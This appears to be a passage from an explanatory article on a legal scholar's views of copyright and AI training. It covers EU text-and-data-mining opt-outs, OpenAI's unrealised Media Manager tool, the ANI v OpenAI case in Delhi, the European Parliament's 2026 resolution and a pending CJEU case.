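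In the 2023 survey, 81% of the research organisations that answered favoured a general research clause, and 82% favoured access to paywalled works under strict public-interest conditions. Among commercial publishers, about 76% would not support a general clause at all, and another 11% would rather reject it. Only about forty commercial publishers answered these questions, so their percentages are rough, but they suggest that even the general clause, the more modest of the two reforms, would meet strong opposition.

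## His views on AI training, opt-outs and licensing

Jütte has set out his views on AI training mainly in three posts for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, published between June 2024 and March 2026. Much of each post describes proposals by a company, a group of lawyers or a parliament, and his own judgements are mostly short comments. He assumes that rightholders may opt out of commercial training under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, but questions whether the opt-out works in practice and who would gain from the proposed reforms. All three posts predate the Indian court order and the CJEU opinion that came later in 2026, and the March post was still the newest on his author page that June.

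### OpenAI's "social contract"

OpenAI published *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) on 7 May 2024, while it was defending several copyright lawsuits in the United States, including one that, according to Fortune (2024), eight newspapers had just filed. The company maintained that learning from protected works is fair use, but it also wanted to help develop a "social contract for content in the AI age" and promised to respect the choices of creators and content owners. Since the previous summer, website operators had been able to keep its crawler out with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. OpenAI admitted that this was incomplete. It announced Media Manager, a tool that would let owners identify their works and specify whether the company could train on them, and hoped to have it ready by 2025.

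In *Open AI's vison for a social contract*, Jütte (2024) thought the lawsuits were the real reason for OpenAI's statement. His main criticism was that OpenAI presented a legal duty as a mission. Anyone who mines works commercially in the EU already has to respect opt-outs, so a promise to respect owners' "choices" adds nothing to European law. He also remarked in passing that machine learning is "arguably" not equivalent to human learning, although OpenAI implied that it was in its fair use argument.

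The main criticism needs a qualification because, as Jütte himself notes, American law contains no duty to respect opt-outs. A company that made its training copies in the United States could therefore argue in May 2024 that it was promising more than the law required. His description fits better now than when he wrote it, because the AI Act's opt-out duty, which is meant to cover training abroad as well, has applied since August 2025.

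### One photograph on three websites

The more practical objection is that robots.txt works site by site, so website operators decide whether to opt out, and they aren't necessarily the rightholders. Suppose a photographer puts a picture on her own site and licenses it to a newspaper, and a fan reposts it on a blog. She and the newspaper block OpenAI's crawler, but the blogger doesn't. The crawler skips two copies but downloads the third, which is just as useful for training, so the two blocks don't protect her. To prevent this, she would have to find every copy and persuade every operator to block the crawler.

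The photographer may still be protected, because Article 4 covers only works that the developer can lawfully access, and the blogger had no permission to post the picture. But a crawler can't tell a licensed copy from an unlicensed one. If the blogger had a licence, the answer would depend on whether the reservation on the photographer's own site also covers copies on other sites. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) lists this among the questions that EU law leaves open, along with whether an opt-out made after the mining counts.

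An opt-out can also fail because of its form. A German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, for downloading one of his pictures. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court found that LAION was entitled to download it because the opt-out was not machine-readable, according to Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. The lower court, also in Hamburg, had taken a different view of what makes an opt-out effective.

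Media Manager was meant to identify works wherever they appeared. The photographer would register her picture, and OpenAI would look for matches in the material it had collected and leave out all three copies. Jütte saw that this would give rightholders back control. In return, they would presumably have to supply OpenAI with large amounts of metadata (information about who owns which work) and samples of the works. The resulting database would be valuable to the company even if it could use the data only to carry out opt-outs.

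He compared OpenAI's plan to upload filtering under Article 17 of the CDSM Directive, which also relies on information from rightholders. In both cases, enforcement becomes a private matter between a company and a rightholder. The EU legislature had imposed that arrangement on platforms, whereas OpenAI was proposing it voluntarily.

Jütte thought a direct channel would let OpenAI and rightholders negotiate licences more efficiently than the opt-out does. Large rightholders could decide which products may use their works and keep those works out of competing products. He also thought a consent-based model might contain the conflict better than lawsuits, "at least for some stakeholders".

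OpenAI missed its own deadline for Media Manager, its opt-out tool. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told the news site TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority." By January 2025 the company had stopped mentioning the tool, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). OpenAI had last given an update in August 2024, when it said the tool was still in development, and no launch seems to have followed. Jütte's prediction about the database therefore remains untested, and the photographer is left with blocking one site at a time. Even a working tool might not have helped her much. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, told TechCrunch that most creators would never hear of it.

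The metadata problem would remain without Media Manager, because any opt-out that follows a work from site to site needs information about the work. *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (Senftleben, 2025) links to Jütte's post and gives the example of a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works on behalf of its members. If the society opts out for all its members, it has to tell AI companies whom it represents, which works are covered and where to find them online. The companies then learn more about the market for content from people who are refusing to supply it.

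### Human and machine learning in Delhi

In May 2025 Jütte and Pragya Jha published a post, *Does Human Learning equal Machine Learning?*, about a case in India, where the copyright statute has no TDM exception or opt-out. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission. The court appointed two advisers, who disagreed about whether an existing exception could apply. Most of the post reports the advisers' arguments and ANI's.

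Adarsh Ramanujan, an advocate, divided training into three stages: collecting and storing the raw text, tokenising it (splitting it into short units and converting them into numbers), and training the model on the result. He thought that tokenising did not infringe because it did not reproduce the original expression, but that collecting the text and training the model infringed unless OpenAI could show that an exception covered them. ANI's lawyer adopted the three stages but argued that all of them infringed, because converting an article into numbers is a form of adaptation.

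Arul Scaria, a law professor, treated the process as a whole. He argued that a developer extracts information from the articles and does not use their expression. In his view, a machine learns much as a person does, so the exceptions that let people use works for learning and research should also cover machines, including those of commercial companies. The weak point of the comparison is that a developer has to copy every article before a model can learn from it, whereas a person can read an article without copying it.

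Jütte and Jha leaned towards Ramanujan on the law as it stood, but did not say which adviser ought to win. They described Ramanujan's position as an account of what the law is, and Scaria's as a suggestion of how to read it given AI's importance to the Indian economy. They added that Ramanujan's approach matched the government's 2024 statement to parliament that commercial users of generative AI need permission unless an exception applies. They thought the government might legislate to fill the gap if OpenAI lost.

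On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to grant ANI an interim injunction. According to AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), he accepted that storing articles for training engages the reproduction right, but provisionally found that OpenAI could rely on India's fair dealing exception for "private or personal use, including research". He considered the use private because only OpenAI's own models had access to the stored text. He also thought that research could be commercial and that it would be regressive to limit the word to human researchers. ANI had not shown that it had lost business or that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Conventus Law notes that all the articles ANI cited dated from August or September 2024, after the training data for the models in question had ended.

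The judge thus came close to Scaria's result by finding that "research" doesn't require a human researcher, and didn't have to decide whether machines learn as people do. The order also counts against Jütte and Jha's suggestion that Ramanujan had simply described existing law, though not decisively, because the case still has to go to trial and ANI has appealed. ANI argues that Indian law provides for "fair dealing" and not "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). On that argument, a use must fit a purpose listed in the statute, however fair it may otherwise seem. On 15 September the court asked OpenAI to respond.

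When considering whether to grant the injunction, the judge also held it against ANI that it could have blocked OpenAI's crawler from its website but had not. A rightholder in India may therefore be worse off for failing to opt out, even though the statute has no opt-out provision. But ANI sells its articles to other news outlets, which publish them on their own sites, and part of its complaint was that OpenAI had used those copies. Blocking the crawler from its own site would not have kept them out of the training data, so ANI was in the same position as the photographer.

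### The European Parliament's resolution

The third post assesses a resolution on copyright and generative AI that the European Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the text. The resolution is not binding, but the European Commission must respond and give reasons if it decides not to act, as the performers' association AEPO-ARTIS notes in *European Parliament adopts INI-report*.

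The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from the premise that present opt-outs are "often impractical" and that current law does too little to get creators paid. Parliament's main remedy is voluntary licensing. It wants the Commission to help collecting societies and AI companies reach agreements sector by sector. A photographers' society, for example, could offer one licence for all its members' pictures, so a developer would not have to negotiate with thousands of people. Rightholders could refuse to take part and could set their own price. Parliament explicitly opposed a global licence in exchange for a flat fee.

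The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks, would support these negotiations and keep a central list of opt-outs in a few standard machine-readable formats. The photographer could then register an opt-out that covers her picture wherever it appears, although developers would still need a reliable way to recognise the picture. OpenAI promised something similar with Media Manager, but here a public body would be in charge, which would ease Jütte's earlier concern about private enforcement. He thinks the EUIPO could set European and possibly global standards, though he also sees a risk of too much bureaucracy.

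Parliament also proposed a rebuttable presumption of use. The photographer can hardly prove now that a company trained on her picture, because she can't inspect the training data. Under the proposal, developers would have to publish an itemised list of the protected works they used. If a developer failed to do so, a court would presume that it had used her picture unless the developer proved otherwise. If she won, the developer would also pay her reasonable legal costs. Jütte traces the idea to similar presumptions in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. He points out that developers would have to keep track of their training material whether they wanted to publish the list or rebut the presumption.

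### Licensing or a statutory payment

In *Axel Voss’ Good Intention*, Jütte calls the general approach and most of the measures "laudable", but says the focus on licensing "seems premature". Clearer opt-outs and more transparency will help larger rightholders, who can handle the negotiations that follow an opt-out. He found no clear evidence that the reforms would spread the economic benefits of generative AI any further. He thinks Parliament should at least have explored other options.

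He seems to understate how much control Parliament wants to give rightholders outside the press. He writes that full freedom to negotiate would be reserved for the press and news media. Parliament does single out the press in the adopted text, but it also insists that rightholders in general must remain free to decide whether to license their works to AI companies and at what price.

The main alternative is a statutory remuneration right, under which AI companies could train on protected works without asking but would have to pay. Senftleben, who favours a scheme of this kind, calls the opt-out a "lose-lose scenario", because when a rightholder refuses, the developer gets no data and the rightholder gets no money. A licence solves this only for rightholders that a developer is willing to negotiate with, and he expects these to be the owners of large catalogues. Models trained mostly on such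 catalogues would also neglect smaller languages and cultures. He proposes that AI companies pay a levy to collecting societies, which would distribute it to authors and other rightholders. The photographer would receive a share without negotiating, but she could no longer keep her picture out of the training data.

AEPO-ARTIS welcomed the resolution, including its support for collective management. It had also asked for collecting societies to represent performers by default, an option Parliament suggested exploring for journalists, but the main parties had already agreed not to change the text. The association takes "voluntary" to mean mainly that Parliament rejected a levy system in which rightholders must grant a licence and the government sets the price. In its view, performers who had to bargain through a collecting society would still be free to set their own price as a group. Parliament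 did ask the Commission to make collective licences accessible to individual creators and small companies. That may not be enough, because small collecting societies may also struggle to get AI companies' attention, a problem Senftleben pointed out in 2025.

Jütte does not choose between statutory remuneration and voluntary licensing. He accepts that statutory remuneration would create more legal certainty, but objects that nobody has proved it would benefit the creative sector. That is hard to prove for a scheme few countries have tried, and nobody has proved it for voluntary licensing either. His argument supports further study better than it supports any particular reform, and he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

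India's government proposed something close to Senftleben's model in a December 2025 working paper, which favours a mandatory blanket licence for AI training with royalties for rightholders. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Bansal thought developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. That is a good argument against individual licences but a weaker one against a single statutory payment, which would spare developers separate negotiations.

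The European Copyright Society's 2025 opinion deals more directly with who is ultimately paid. Two of Jütte's co-authors, Péter Mezei and João Pedro Quintais, helped to draft it. Like Jütte, the society treats the TDM exceptions as applicable to training, though not to every stage of it. It distinguishes authors and performers from the companies that hold their rights. If a publisher licenses its catalogue to an AI company, the writers should receive an appropriate and proportionate share, as Article 18 of the CDSM Directive already requires when others exploit their works. Because each share may be very small, the society suggests considering a remuneration right that authors would keep after transferring their copyright, or payments by AI companies into cultural funds.

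Licensing and statutory remuneration can therefore be combined. The photographer's agency could negotiate a licence, and she could still have her own claim to payment. Jütte doesn't discuss this, but it would address his complaint that the benefits might reach only a small group of larger rightholders.

His broader reservation about the resolution is that another "painful micro-reform" could leave the EU less willing to undertake the general overhaul of copyright that he has wanted since his 2017 book.

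### The first generative AI case at the CJEU

Opting out matters only if Article 4 covers AI training. If it doesn't, developers will generally need permission anyway. In 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music collecting society. As Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026) explain in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, the court held that training creates copies inside the model and that the TDM exceptions do not cover those copies.

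The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over articles that its Gemini chatbot allegedly used. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

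Advocate General Szpunar discussed training anyway in his opinion (Szpunar, 2026), but warned that some of his views on hypothetical questions were provisional. He thinks that training involves reproducing works and that the three-step test does not justify reading the TDM exception more narrowly. If the CJEU agrees, rightholders who want to keep their works out of commercial training will have to rely on the opt-out, despite its practical weaknesses.

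Szpunar was less favourable to Google on retrieval, where a chatbot fetches current articles from the web to answer a user's question. He thought this could infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Parliament had asked in March for a rule requiring the publisher's express consent for such uses, so existing law may already provide part of what it wanted.

*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. Jütte's objection to the resolution is similar. The case was still under deliberation after the November opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, they will rule on retrieval and leave training for a later case.
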